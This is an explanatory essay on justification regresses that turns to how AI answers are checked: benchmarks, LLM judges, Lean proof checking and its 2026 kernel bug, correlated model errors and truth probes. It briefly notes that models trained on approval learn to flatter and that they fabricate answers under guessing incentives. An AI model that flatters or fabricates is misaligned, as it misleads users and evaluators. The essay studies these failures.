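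Mayo (2006) proposes a stricter idea of a severe test, on which a claim passes only if it would very probably have failed had it been false. The eclipse photographs were a fairly severe test of the claim that starlight bends by roughly 1.75 arcseconds, because a bend half that size would probably have given different results. The photographs were a much less severe test of Einstein's whole theory. Musgrave complains that this idea doesn't help us decide which large theories to believe. Mayo answers that a theory can be the best tested so far without having been tested well, just as the fastest runner in a village may be slow.

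Mayo also wants some assurance that believing the best-tested theories is a reliable method. Musgrave replies that a method, like a belief, is reasonable until somebody shows something wrong with it. He admits that this defends critical rationalism by its own standard, but *Is it true that all epistemic principles can only be defended circularly?* (2014) reports his view that no general principle can do better. He also doesn't think it is much of an achievement for a principle to meet its own standard. The principle "It is reasonable to believe anything said in a paper by Alan Musgrave" would do so if he asserted it in a paper, but he calls that principle crazy.

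If "justified" means only that a belief is reasonable to hold, Musgrave has a theory of justification after all. His view of perception is close to Pryor's. The remaining disagreement is whether what makes a belief reasonable must also make it likely to be true. BonJour insisted that it must, and without that requirement Musgrave has trouble explaining why someone who wants true beliefs should prefer those that have survived criticism.

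### Rules that arguing presupposes

Karl-Otto Apel thought that criticism couldn't replace justification because criticism depends on justification. He held that people can't argue for or against the basic rules of argument without already relying on them. For example, someone who gives reasons why nobody should care about reasons is relying on the practice they reject. Apel accepted fallibilism in the empirical sciences but not about these rules. His ally Wolfgang Kuhlmann added that the trilemma is a problem only for people who treat the rules as a theory to derive from something else. He thought that anyone who reflects on what they are doing as they argue will find that they already follow the rules.

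Albert mocked this argument with the Baron's swamp story. Havlík recounts that Albert also accused its supporters of inventing a "strictly reflexive" attitude to protect their favourite claims from criticism, and that by 1982 he considered the debate closed.

Albert had the better case, though mockery wasn't the best way to make it. Needing a rule to argue doesn't make the rule correct, and people sometimes discredit a principle by using it. Many logicians around 1900 relied on the principle that every condition defines a set. Russell applied it to the condition "is not a member of itself" and got a set that is a member of itself if and only if it isn't, so logicians had to give up the principle. Apel could correctly answer that Russell still relied on the rule against contradictions. A critic has to keep some rules fixed while examining others, but that doesn't mean any particular rule must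 stay fixed permanently.

In a 2025 reassessment, Havlík treats both positions as attempts to escape the trilemma by changing one of its assumptions. He thinks critical rationalism probably fits modern science best, but that criticism alone can't explain how scientific knowledge becomes so rich, or how scientists improve the standards by which they criticise. To explain both, he turns to "bootstrap rationality", which Agassi, Larry Briskman, Jonas Nilsson and others developed. Agassi compared it to walking quickly through a bog, where each foothold has to last only until the next step. For example, doctors who compare treated and untreated patients may discover that patients' expectations affect the results. They then start hiding who got which treatment, and trust their earlier trials less. Despite its name, bootstrap rationality has little to do with Roxanne's reasoning about her fuel gauge.

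On this view any standard may eventually be revised, but people always have some standards to work with. Havlík concedes that the approach is still marginal in epistemology. The approach describes how standards change better than it explains why the changes are improvements, since people can judge improvement only by the standards they hold at the time. Counter-inductive reasoners, who expect past patterns not to continue, could revise their methods in the same way and be pleased with the results.

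### Suspending judgement

Sextus also refused to give the reasons required by the trilemma, but he suspended judgement and lived by appearances instead of relying on tested guesses. Pyrrhonians eat when they are hungry, follow local customs and practise the trades they have learned. A Pyrrhonian surveyor would write down "312 metres" because surveyors are trained to record what the tape reads, without claiming that the bridge is really that long. Sextus said that tranquillity followed suspension of judgement unexpectedly, as when the painter Apelles gave up trying to paint the foam on a horse's mouth, threw his sponge at the picture and produced the effect he wanted.

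Philosophers dispute whether anybody can live like this. In 1980 Myles Burnyeat argued that somebody who finds the arguments on both sides equally strong already believes something, namely that they are equally strong. Michael Frede answered that Sextus gave up only beliefs that rest on theories about how things really are, and kept ordinary ones. Frede's reading makes the sceptic's life possible but makes scepticism less threatening, because the surveyor may still believe, in the ordinary way, that the bridge is 312 metres long. On either reading, a Pyrrhonian can say little against a bad custom except that other people have different customs.

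### Innocent until proven guilty

Michael Williams thinks the trilemma wrongly assumes that believers must supply grounds whenever anyone asks, while the person asking needs no grounds for doubt. He proposes instead that a belief is in good standing by default until somebody gives a reason to doubt it, much as a court presumes that a defendant is innocent. If someone tells the surveyor "My tape reads 309", she has been given such a reason and must answer it or withdraw her claim. She need not answer someone who just keeps asking "And why do you believe that?", so her chain of reasons can stop. Unlike Wittgenstein's hinges, which people hardly ever question, Williams's defaults include ordinary beliefs that may later lose their standing.

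This fits how people argue, and the stopping point isn't arbitrary in Albert's sense, since anybody with a specific doubt can reopen the question. But the presumption of innocence is a rule about how to treat defendants, and it doesn't make any of them likely to be innocent. Similarly, a belief's default standing may allow people to stop giving reasons for it without indicating whether it is probably true. In a community that trusts horoscopes, they will have default standing too, at least until somebody challenges them by counting the failed predictions.

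### Assumptions that serve a purpose

In *Fundamental Uncertainty*, Gordon Worley argues that people's purposes determine what they assume. The argument, summarised in *The Origin of Uncertainty*, starts from the problem of the criterion, which Worley thinks people can resolve only by assuming something they can't justify. They assume what is useful for the things they care about, and evolution made them care about survival and reproduction. The surveyor made such an assumption when she gave 312 metres a 5 per cent chance before measuring. She could use probability theory to revise that figure but not to choose it. Worley denies that such starting points are arbitrary, because some serve people's purposes better than others.

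Besides explaining how people choose assumptions, Worley concludes that the truth people can know depends on what they care about. Reviewers in a 2026 essay contest on the book resisted this. TAG's *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty* points out that the conclusion is hard to reach for anyone who keeps truth separate from usefulness and accepts a correspondence theory. TAG adds that uncertainty is very uneven, since learning that a method predicts well is much easier than learning what hidden causes make its predictions come true.

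Stanislav Krym, in a review that shares the book's title, accepts most of what Worley says about assumptions. But Krym thinks evidence usually overwhelms modest differences in starting probabilities, and that caring about something affects only which truths people discover. The essay that won the contest applied Worley's argument to itself. If nobody can be certain of anything, nobody can be certain that a particular uncertainty is fundamental, so calling it fundamental may just be an excuse to stop investigating. In *Winners of the Fundamental Uncertainty Essay Contest*, Worley praised that essay for presenting the book's ideas from another perspective, and said Krym's hadn't changed Worley's mind about anything.

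Krym's objection looks decisive against the stronger conclusion, because a bridge has a length even if nobody cares enough to measure it. The weaker claim, that usefulness guides people's assumptions, is plausible, but people still need a way to test those assumptions. The villagers' useful belief about their weak footbridge was false, and only a test would reveal this.

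## What is an AI's answer checked against when it is called true?

A surveyor who doubts a figure for a bridge can measure the bridge, but someone who gets the figure from an AI system usually can't or doesn't bother to. They may instead look the answer up, ask a second AI system or, if the question is mathematical, run a proof-checking program. In each case, a doubter can ask why anyone should trust the check.

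Most of these AI systems are *language models*. Training on a huge collection of text adjusts the model to predict the next piece of a text, and the model then writes answers by predicting one piece after another.

### Are a language model's outputs true or false at all?

A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT for information about himself, and it produced a story in which he had murdered his children. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) mention the case in *Beyond Accuracy* as one of the harms done by AI fabrications. Most people would call the story false, which assumes that ChatGPT's output can be true or false. But some writers doubt that a language model's words are about anything.

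In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and starts impersonating one of the two. It has never seen either island, so Bender and Koller think that its messages remain disconnected from the things the islanders talk about. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, summarises several replies:

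- Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the history of a word can settle what it refers to. They imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory-deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through a text screen. In their view his words still refer to things outside.
- Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold that a model's new sentences have a derived meaning, because the way the model produces them depends on human texts that were intelligible.
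- Quentin Ruyant treats a chatbot's outputs as props in a game of make-believe. He allows that they become real emails or news reports when people adopt them.

Whether an AI's output can be true or false is easier to settle than this dispute. If truthbearers are sentences, as they were for Tarski, then "The bridge is 312 metres long" is an English sentence whatever produced it, and the T-schema gives the condition under which it is true. If truthbearers are propositions, a reader who understands the sentence can ask whether the proposition it expresses is true. An octopus or a language model may have no beliefs, and perhaps it asserts nothing, but a sentence can be false without anybody asserting it. Outputs like "I checked this figure yesterday" are harder, because they have no definite content until somebody settles what "I" refers to.

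### Does a model follow the facts or only the text?

An output can be true by luck, like the tourist's guess about the bridge. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that language models never do much better than this, because they are "coherence engines" with no access to the world. Their argument concerns the transformer, the design behind most language models:

1. Training a transformer on text teaches it which words tend to occur together. It puts "Socrates" near "Athens" because writers mention them together, and not because it has any contact with either.
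2. A transformer has to produce some continuation of whatever text it receives.
3. Where the training text is thin, it produces a continuation that fits, such as a plausible biography of a scholar who never existed.
4. Nothing inside it distinguishes a true continuation from one that merely fits.
5. So no change in training or rewards can stop it from making things up.

In a 2025 paper, OpenAI attributed fabrications to the way tests are scored. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of guessing right would average 0.2 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost half a point, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 points, so admitting ignorance would score higher. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that a model has no knowledge of its own ignorance, so it can't tell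 when to decline. If it learned to write "I don't know", they argue, this would just be another pattern of words.

Step 1 goes too far, because a system that learns only from text may still learn something about what the text describes. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of the state of the board, and when the researchers altered this record, the model's predictions changed. As Reynolds notes, Othello is an unusually favourable case, since the list of moves completely determines where the pieces are. Old documents don't determine a bridge's current length in this way.

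Step 4 is doubtful too. Ackermann and Emanuilov say that a model's low probability for a continuation shows only that the continuation lacks precedent in its training text. But a lack of precedent could still be a useful sign that the answer is unreliable, just as a thermometer is useful without understanding temperature. Only experiments can show how useful it is.

Their own remedy is a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that compares a model's claims with a structured body of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. That is good evidence that an outside check can work, but not that it is the only thing that can. The oracle also depends on whoever compiled the facts.

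### How a fact could reach an answer

Reynolds proposes examining the whole *arrangement*, which includes the model and any records, instruments, checking programs and people that can affect a particular answer, rather than asking whether the model alone follows the facts. For example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" might come from a laboratory with a well-calibrated instrument, or from a language model that has read many laboratory reports and produces a typical number. The truth condition is the same in both cases, but if the sample contained twice as much lead, the laboratory's figure would probably change and the model's would not.

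Facts can affect an AI's answer through its training data or live, while it is answering. Suppose an early report gave a bridge's length as 321 metres, and surveyors later corrected it to 312. A model trained on the corrected reports may benefit from the surveyors' work. This depends on whether the people revising the texts were trying to make them accurate. Propagandists revise their texts to persuade, and a model trained on propaganda inherits those revisions.

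A model stops inheriting corrections when its training ends. If contractors then add three metres to the bridge, the model's answer can't take account of the new length unless the model has a way to get current information, such as searching up-to-date records. The same is true of a model trained against a program that checks its arithmetic. The program corrects the model only during training, and afterwards the model keeps the benefit of those corrections but gets no new ones.

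An arrangement has *corrective control* over an answer if it can detect and repair a new mistake. Reynolds gives five features that this requires:

- *Target access*: changes in the relevant facts reach the arrangement.
- *Detectability*: the arrangement can register a mismatch between its answer and some standard.
- *Independence*: the check doesn't simply repeat the error that produced the answer.
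- *Attribution*: the mismatch is specific enough to indicate what needs changing.
- *Effective uptake*: the arrangement can act on the mismatch in time, and in a way that improves the answer.

All five must lie on one connected path. If a thermometer has a separate monitor that correctly reports when it drifts, but everybody ignores the reports, the arrangement lacks effective uptake. Feedback can also correct the wrong thing. Models trained on people's approval may learn to flatter, which is an accurate response to what the raters like.

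This framework helps with the problem of how reliabilism should describe a process. "Answering medical questions", for example, may be reliable on average even if the system, though good at quoting guidelines, is bad at judging a patient's present condition. Reynolds suggests describing the process by its routes, and fixing the description before seeing how well the system does.

The framework makes predictions that nobody has yet tested on real systems. One is that access to medical records and guidelines should help a model with questions those documents answer, while a measuring tool should help with questions about a patient's current state. If the documents helped equally with both, that would count against the framework. But a much simpler theory, that systems do better when they have the information a question calls for, makes the same prediction. Reynolds therefore proposes a harder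 test, in which the framework must predict the results of new combinations of tools and tasks better than the simpler theory does. So far there are only simulations showing how to run this comparison, and in one simulated world the simpler theory was enough. The distinction between inherited and live correction doesn't depend on these results, because a model that nobody updates can't reflect a later change to the bridge.

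### What does a benchmark score measure?

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions for comparing AI systems. Many benchmarks come with a *reference answer* for each question, and a system's score is the percentage of its answers that match. Li and colleagues observe that "accuracy" often means this sort of agreement with a dataset chosen in advance, and they warn against confusing it with truth, which they think also involves social coherence and context. The warning holds even without that view of truth, because a reference answer can be wrong. If a benchmark gives the bridge's length as 309 metres and contractors later extend it to 312, a system that correctly answers 312 is marked wrong.

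Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one right answer, and 50 of its reference answers are wrong. System A answers every question correctly. System B makes some mistakes, but on 40 of those 50 questions it gives the same wrong answer as the benchmark, perhaps because both relied on the same website.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers to the 950 sound questions | 950 | 930 |
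| True answers to the 50 faulty questions | 50 | 10 |
| Matches on the 50 faulty questions | 0 | 40 |
| Score | 95% | 97% |
| Answers that are true | 100% | 94% |

System B gets the higher score although fewer of its answers are true. On the sound questions, an answer is true exactly when it matches the reference answer, so a system's score can differ from its percentage of true answers by at most 5 points. One system's score can be too high while the other's is too low, so only a lead of more than 10 points guarantees that the leader gave more true answers.

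Wrong reference answers matter more as systems improve. A system that answered every question correctly except 10 of the sound ones would lose 60 points on this benchmark, 50 of them because the reference answers are wrong.

Programming benchmarks usually check an AI's program against tests instead of a reference answer. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) got a language model to pass the tests for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a well-known benchmark of this kind. But Yin warns that the tests for most problems include only three to five checks, so a faulty program can pass. The perfect score therefore shows only that each program gave the right results on a few inputs.

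Matching a reference answer also can't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-supported conclusion. Yin gave a model 20 fictional medical cases, and reviewers faulted two of its diagnoses for drawing confident conclusions from too little evidence. A simple rule that flagged cases with missing laboratory results caught both, along with a third that a human reviewer had marked as correct. Yin both wrote the rule and decided that the reviewer was wrong, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a person's label may need checking as much as a model's answer.

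### Who judges the judge?

A reference answer is hard to apply when the AI writes a paragraph instead of a number, so researchers often use a second language model as a judge. If the judge follows a reference answer, it will repeat any mistake in that answer. For example, if the reference answer is 309 metres but the true figure is 312, the judge will mark "312 metres" wrong. Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be much the same as what the first model learned.

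An accurate judge can be useless if it accepts the wrong answers it is meant to catch. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time, on true and false answers alike, catches 90 of the wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything is also right 90 per cent of the time, because 900 of the answers are true, but it catches none of the wrong ones. This is why Reynolds wants to know how often a checker repeats an error when the model is wrong, as well as how accurate it is overall.

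Researchers can test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels or with those of another AI judge. Then they need to check the labels or the second judge too. Yin writes that "every judge needs a judge," and the Münchhausen trilemma applies to a judge's verdict as it does to any other reason. The first step in Yin's proposal for ending the regress is to sort checks by where their standard comes from.

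| Level | What the verdict depends on | What passing is supposed to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An AI system's own judgement | Nothing |
| 1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem | The answer fits the rules |
| 2 | An independent standard, such as a measurement or a known right answer | The proposed answer is correct |
| 3 | A procedure that settles one precisely defined property | The answer is correct and leaves nothing out |
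| 4 | A proof system for a whole subject | The same, throughout that subject |

A fifth level, which would guarantee complete answers to every possible question, is impossible. The equation x² = 2x shows the difference between levels 2 and 3. If a system answers "x = 2", substituting 2 gives 4 = 4, and the answer passes. But x = 0 is also a solution, and substitution can't reveal it because it only tests the solutions given. A program that solves the whole equation and compares its solutions with the system's would find the omission. Yin's own system missed a solution in this way on a harder problem.

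A check at level 0 may still work well in practice. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a package of checks for AI systems, uses language models as judges. When Yin set up its fact check properly, the judge caught contradictory statements in all 30 trials. When Yin switched on the fact-checking setting without enabling the check itself, contradictory statements got through all 30 times, with no warning.

According to Yin, a chain of judges can properly end in three ways: with a definition, a conventional standard such as a unit of measurement, or a small program that settles the matter by fixed rules. It can't end with another language model, because that model's errors are likely to be related to those it is supposed to catch.

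That is a good rule for choosing where to stop, but it doesn't answer the sceptic. The definition of the metre can't be mistaken, but it doesn't show that a particular tape is accurate. Yin accepts a similar point, saying that whether a check tests the right property is a further question that needs its own standard. For most questions about the world, the best available check is at level 2, where the chain ends at a measurement or record that might be wrong. A modest foundationalist would accept this, provided the measurement is good.

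Yin's experiments in mathematics show that a reliable check can be applied to the wrong thing. The checking program gave the right verdict on all 42 trial cases. But a language model solved all 20 problems on its own, and only 16, 15 and 13 in three runs when it had to break each problem into parts for the program to check. The model often broke the problems up badly, and the program could check only the parts it received.

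### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics offers the strongest kind of check, which is formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that a computer normally does the checking. Mathematicians have produced formal proofs of the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem, among others.

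AI researchers most often use a program called Lean to check proofs. People and AI systems can construct a Lean proof by any method, but a small part of the program, called the *kernel*, must then check every step. The check is the same whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof. If the kernel works properly, a proof that passes establishes the statement written at the top, given Lean's axioms. But the kernel could have a bug, and the statement might not be the one people meant.

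The first question came up in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, which passed both Lean and a second checker, nanoda. It relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, so it did not disprove the conjecture.

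*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, describes what followed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to build a short proof of a contradiction, and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. The mistake was in the program, not in the logical theory it implements, so it had nothing to do with Gödel's second theorem. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar had used a week-old version of it with an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed.

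In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who developed a rival proof checker called Isabelle, says he knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed. He compares using one to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. But as de Moura points out, the false proof got through only because two programs had different bugs. Anyone who had run it through the latest version of nanoda should have seen it fail.

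Second checkers have to be independent, like witnesses. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had copied the relevant part of Lean's design. In a release note, Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing (Lean, 2026). Slides from Lean list several existing checkers and invite anyone to submit another, on the grounds that disagreements between two checkers reveal bugs that neither would find alone.

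The second question arose in January 2026 in a project to formalise results related to the prime number theorem. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, reports that AlphaProof, an AI system for proving theorems, very quickly produced a correct proof of the wrong inequality. An AI coding assistant had translated the inequality the project needed into Lean using whole-number division, in which 3/2 is 1, so n^(3/2) became n. When n is 100, the intended quantity is 1,000, but the one in the proof is 100.

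Tao had looked over the translation and missed the mistake. He thought a human might have noticed how suspiciously easy the inequality was to prove. He also thought somebody would have found the mistake anyway when they tried to use the inequality in a later step and it didn't fit. This safeguard works for intermediate steps, but somebody still has to read the final theorem and check that it has the intended meaning.

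### Does the regress remain?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, some with Lean proofs. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that machine checking can't do what its supporters want. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it and using it. They now make three objections to relying on Lean.

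Their objection about specification is that a perfect proof is worthless if the definitions are wrong. In 1750 Euler stated that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of its corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians needed about a hundred years to work out which solids the formula covers. This is the problem Tao ran into, on a much larger scale. The objection applies equally to proofs that people write and read, as Euler's case shows.

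DeMillo and Lipton base their objection about the regress on the question "Who checks the checker?" Trusting a Lean proof means trusting Lean's kernel, the compiler that translated it into machine code, the operating system, and the people who wrote them. They conclude that nothing has ended the regress, and that a proof nobody can follow through every layer is a "dogmatic assertion". Albert used almost the same words for every point at which a justification stops.

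This argument works against certainty but is much weaker against relying on Lean, for the same reasons that the trilemma is weaker against justification than against certainty. Lean's kernel is a stopping point that anyone can test again with a different program on a different machine. DeMillo and Lipton also include the AI's reasoning among the things a mathematician has to trust, but the kernel checks a proof without relying on how anyone found it.

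Their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They blame the Collatz case on "shared architectural blind spots", but de Moura traces it to two unrelated bugs. Lean4lean does fit their description. They also cite errors that led OpenAI to withdraw some of its papers. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, the three papers withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean proofs. If anything, that counts in favour of machine checking. Xena's advice is to treat Lean code as an important signal, but to run some tests on it first if an AI system wrote it.

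Machine checking has also removed doubts that remained after people had read a proof. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, spent much of 2019 on a proof and still had what he called "small lingering doubts". In 2020 he challenged others to formalise it. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections, although they did not fully understand the proof when they started.

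DeMillo and Lipton's remaining objection is that a proof nobody can read is useless even if it is correct, because mathematicians learn new ideas by studying proofs. They have a point about what mathematicians value, but their objection is about understanding. A theorem can be true, and people can have excellent reason to believe it, before anybody understands why it holds.

Some results hardly depend on a proof checker. A polynomial map uses polynomials to send each point to another point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if the map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses it. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he found it with Anthropic's model Claude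 Fable 5, and that several independent mathematicians have verified it.

Finding the map was hard, but *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) calls checking it a brief calculation. The check is to work out the determinant and show that the map can't be reversed. Two points that the map sends to the same place are enough to show that it can't be reversed, just as squaring can't be reversed because 2 and −2 both give 4. Computer-checked proofs are also available. Lean proofs appeared on the day of the announcement, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent check in Isabelle. A sceptic could still ask what justifies trusting multiplication, but a mathematician who doubts the counterexample can settle the matter with pencil and paper.

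## Does agreement show that an AI's answers are true?

When no measurement or reference answer is available to check an AI's answer, people may compare it with other answers. They can ask the same model again, ask a different model, or search the numbers inside a model for a pattern that behaves as truth should. Each method uses coherence as a test of truth, as Blanshard did, and people can use these tests whatever theory of truth they hold.

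### Asking the same model again

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. If somebody asks for the length of the bridge ten times and gets ten different figures, the model is plainly guessing. If it answers 321 metres all ten times, it may have learned the right length or a misprint. Repeating the question can't show which, just as the surveyor couldn't discover her tape's fault by measuring with it again.

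Researchers call this kind of agreement *self-consistency*. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested it with 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students asked each question 50 times. Some were graduate-level science questions with four options, and others came from a mathematics contest where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

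Agreement correlated with correctness in every comparison, but only weakly. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 for science and from 0.31 to 0.59 for mathematics. They may have been higher for mathematics because, as in the example of the witnesses, random mistakes rarely coincide when there are a thousand possible answers.

The most consistent model was also the most overconfident. The full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time on 77 per cent of the science results, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but it reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong in 36 per cent of the cases where it did. On 28 per cent of the science questions, the full model was confidently wrong for every student who asked, so one student's wording doesn't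 explain those mistakes. Part of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions, which people can detect by shuffling the options. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the 48 per cent may not hold for newer ones, but repeating a question doesn't reveal a stable error in a model of any age.

### Asking a different model

Many models learn from much the same text, so they may repeat the same errors, like witnesses who have read the same newspaper. A second model might still not have learned the same misprint.

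Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

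We can do a calculation like the one about witnesses for two models that each answer 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they make mistakes independently, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent. If their wrong answers match one time in three, they agree on a wrong answer on 3 per cent of questions. The chance that an agreed answer is right is then 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.03), or 94 per cent. That chance is lower if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

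| How the two models go wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| On independent questions, with wrong answers matching a third of the time | 94% |
| On independent questions, with wrong answers matching 60% of the time | 90% |
| Both wrong on 20% of questions instead of 9%, with wrong answers matching 60% of the time | 83% |
| Always on the same questions, with the same wrong answers | 70% |

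In the last row, the second model adds nothing to the first.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily make the answer more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

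Shared mistakes also distort the scores that AI judges give. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. It underrates models more accurate than itself, because it can't give credit for right answers to questions it gets wrong.

### Contradictions and shared flips

Agreement between models is more informative if the models are also asked about the opposite claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a person can see this without knowing any arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake.

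But a model may accept "larger" and reject "smaller" when the reverse is correct. Gorbett and colleagues call this a *flip*. The model's answers are consistent, but both are wrong. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of the ten, the check exposes those six shared mistakes and misses the other four. No method could find those four from the same verdicts without some assumption about which claims are true, because the same verdicts would be correct if the claims both models accept were true and the ones they reject were false.

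The researchers tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download. In three sets of claims about short texts and film reviews, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The minimum that the check could prove false was 2 to 11 per cent. Among simple factual statements that both models accepted, fewer than 3 per cent were false. These figures allow for some models' tendency to say yes too often.

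Checking a model's answers for contradictions also becomes less useful as models become more consistent. Training a model not to contradict itself removes contradictions that would have exposed its mistakes, but may not correct the mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and let r be the correlation between their mistakes. Then

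rate of false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the models accept 10 and 5 per cent of false claims and make mistakes independently, r is 0 and the share that both accept is 0.5 per cent. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average the researchers found for the models' answers, this share rises to about 2.1 per cent. It can't exceed 5 per cent, the rate for the better model. The formula also shows that people can reduce false agreement by using more accurate models or models that differ.

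### Looking for truth inside a model

A model's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. For instance, a model that has learned to imitate people may repeat a popular mistake even though its internal state distinguishes the mistake from the truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find internal signals that distinguish true statements from false ones, without using labels that mark which are true.

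As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula that turns activations into a verdict. Burns and colleagues searched for a probe as follows:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions, and subtract the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No".
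3. Look for a probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability p and the "No" version a probability q, with p + q as close to 1 as possible.
4. Also make the smaller of p and q as close to 0 as possible. Otherwise a probe could succeed by answering 0.5 to everything.

The search minimised (p + q − 1)² plus the square of the smaller probability, averaged over all the questions. Across ten sets of questions and five models, the resulting probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. When the researchers put questions with wrong answers before each new question, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but its probe did no worse. This suggested that the probe was detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give.

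But the two conditions don't determine which of the probe's verdicts means "true", because swapping p and q for every question leaves the score unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, and suggested that statements containing "and" could in principle be used to identify the correct one.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. If the number is even, the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. If it is odd, the probe does the reverse. The score is perfect because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. But this probe would deny that cats are mammals, because "Are cats mammals?"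 has three words.

A second theorem covers probes that don't get a perfect score. If the scoring is slightly corrected, then for any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is another probe that sorts them that way and scores exactly as well as the first.

Russell made the same objection, that too many sets of propositions are coherent, but about novels rather than formulas. Burns and colleagues needed only a test of truth, not a definition. But they had justified their test by saying that few features other than truth would have the required structure, and the theorem shows that every yes-or-no feature can have it. The theorem doesn't show that a search will find a feature unrelated to truth, or that a simple probe could express one.

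Experiments showed that this can happen. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and searched for a probe that would separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and did no better than chance on the reviews. In a more realistic version, each text reported whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion, or perhaps just whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one she had used.

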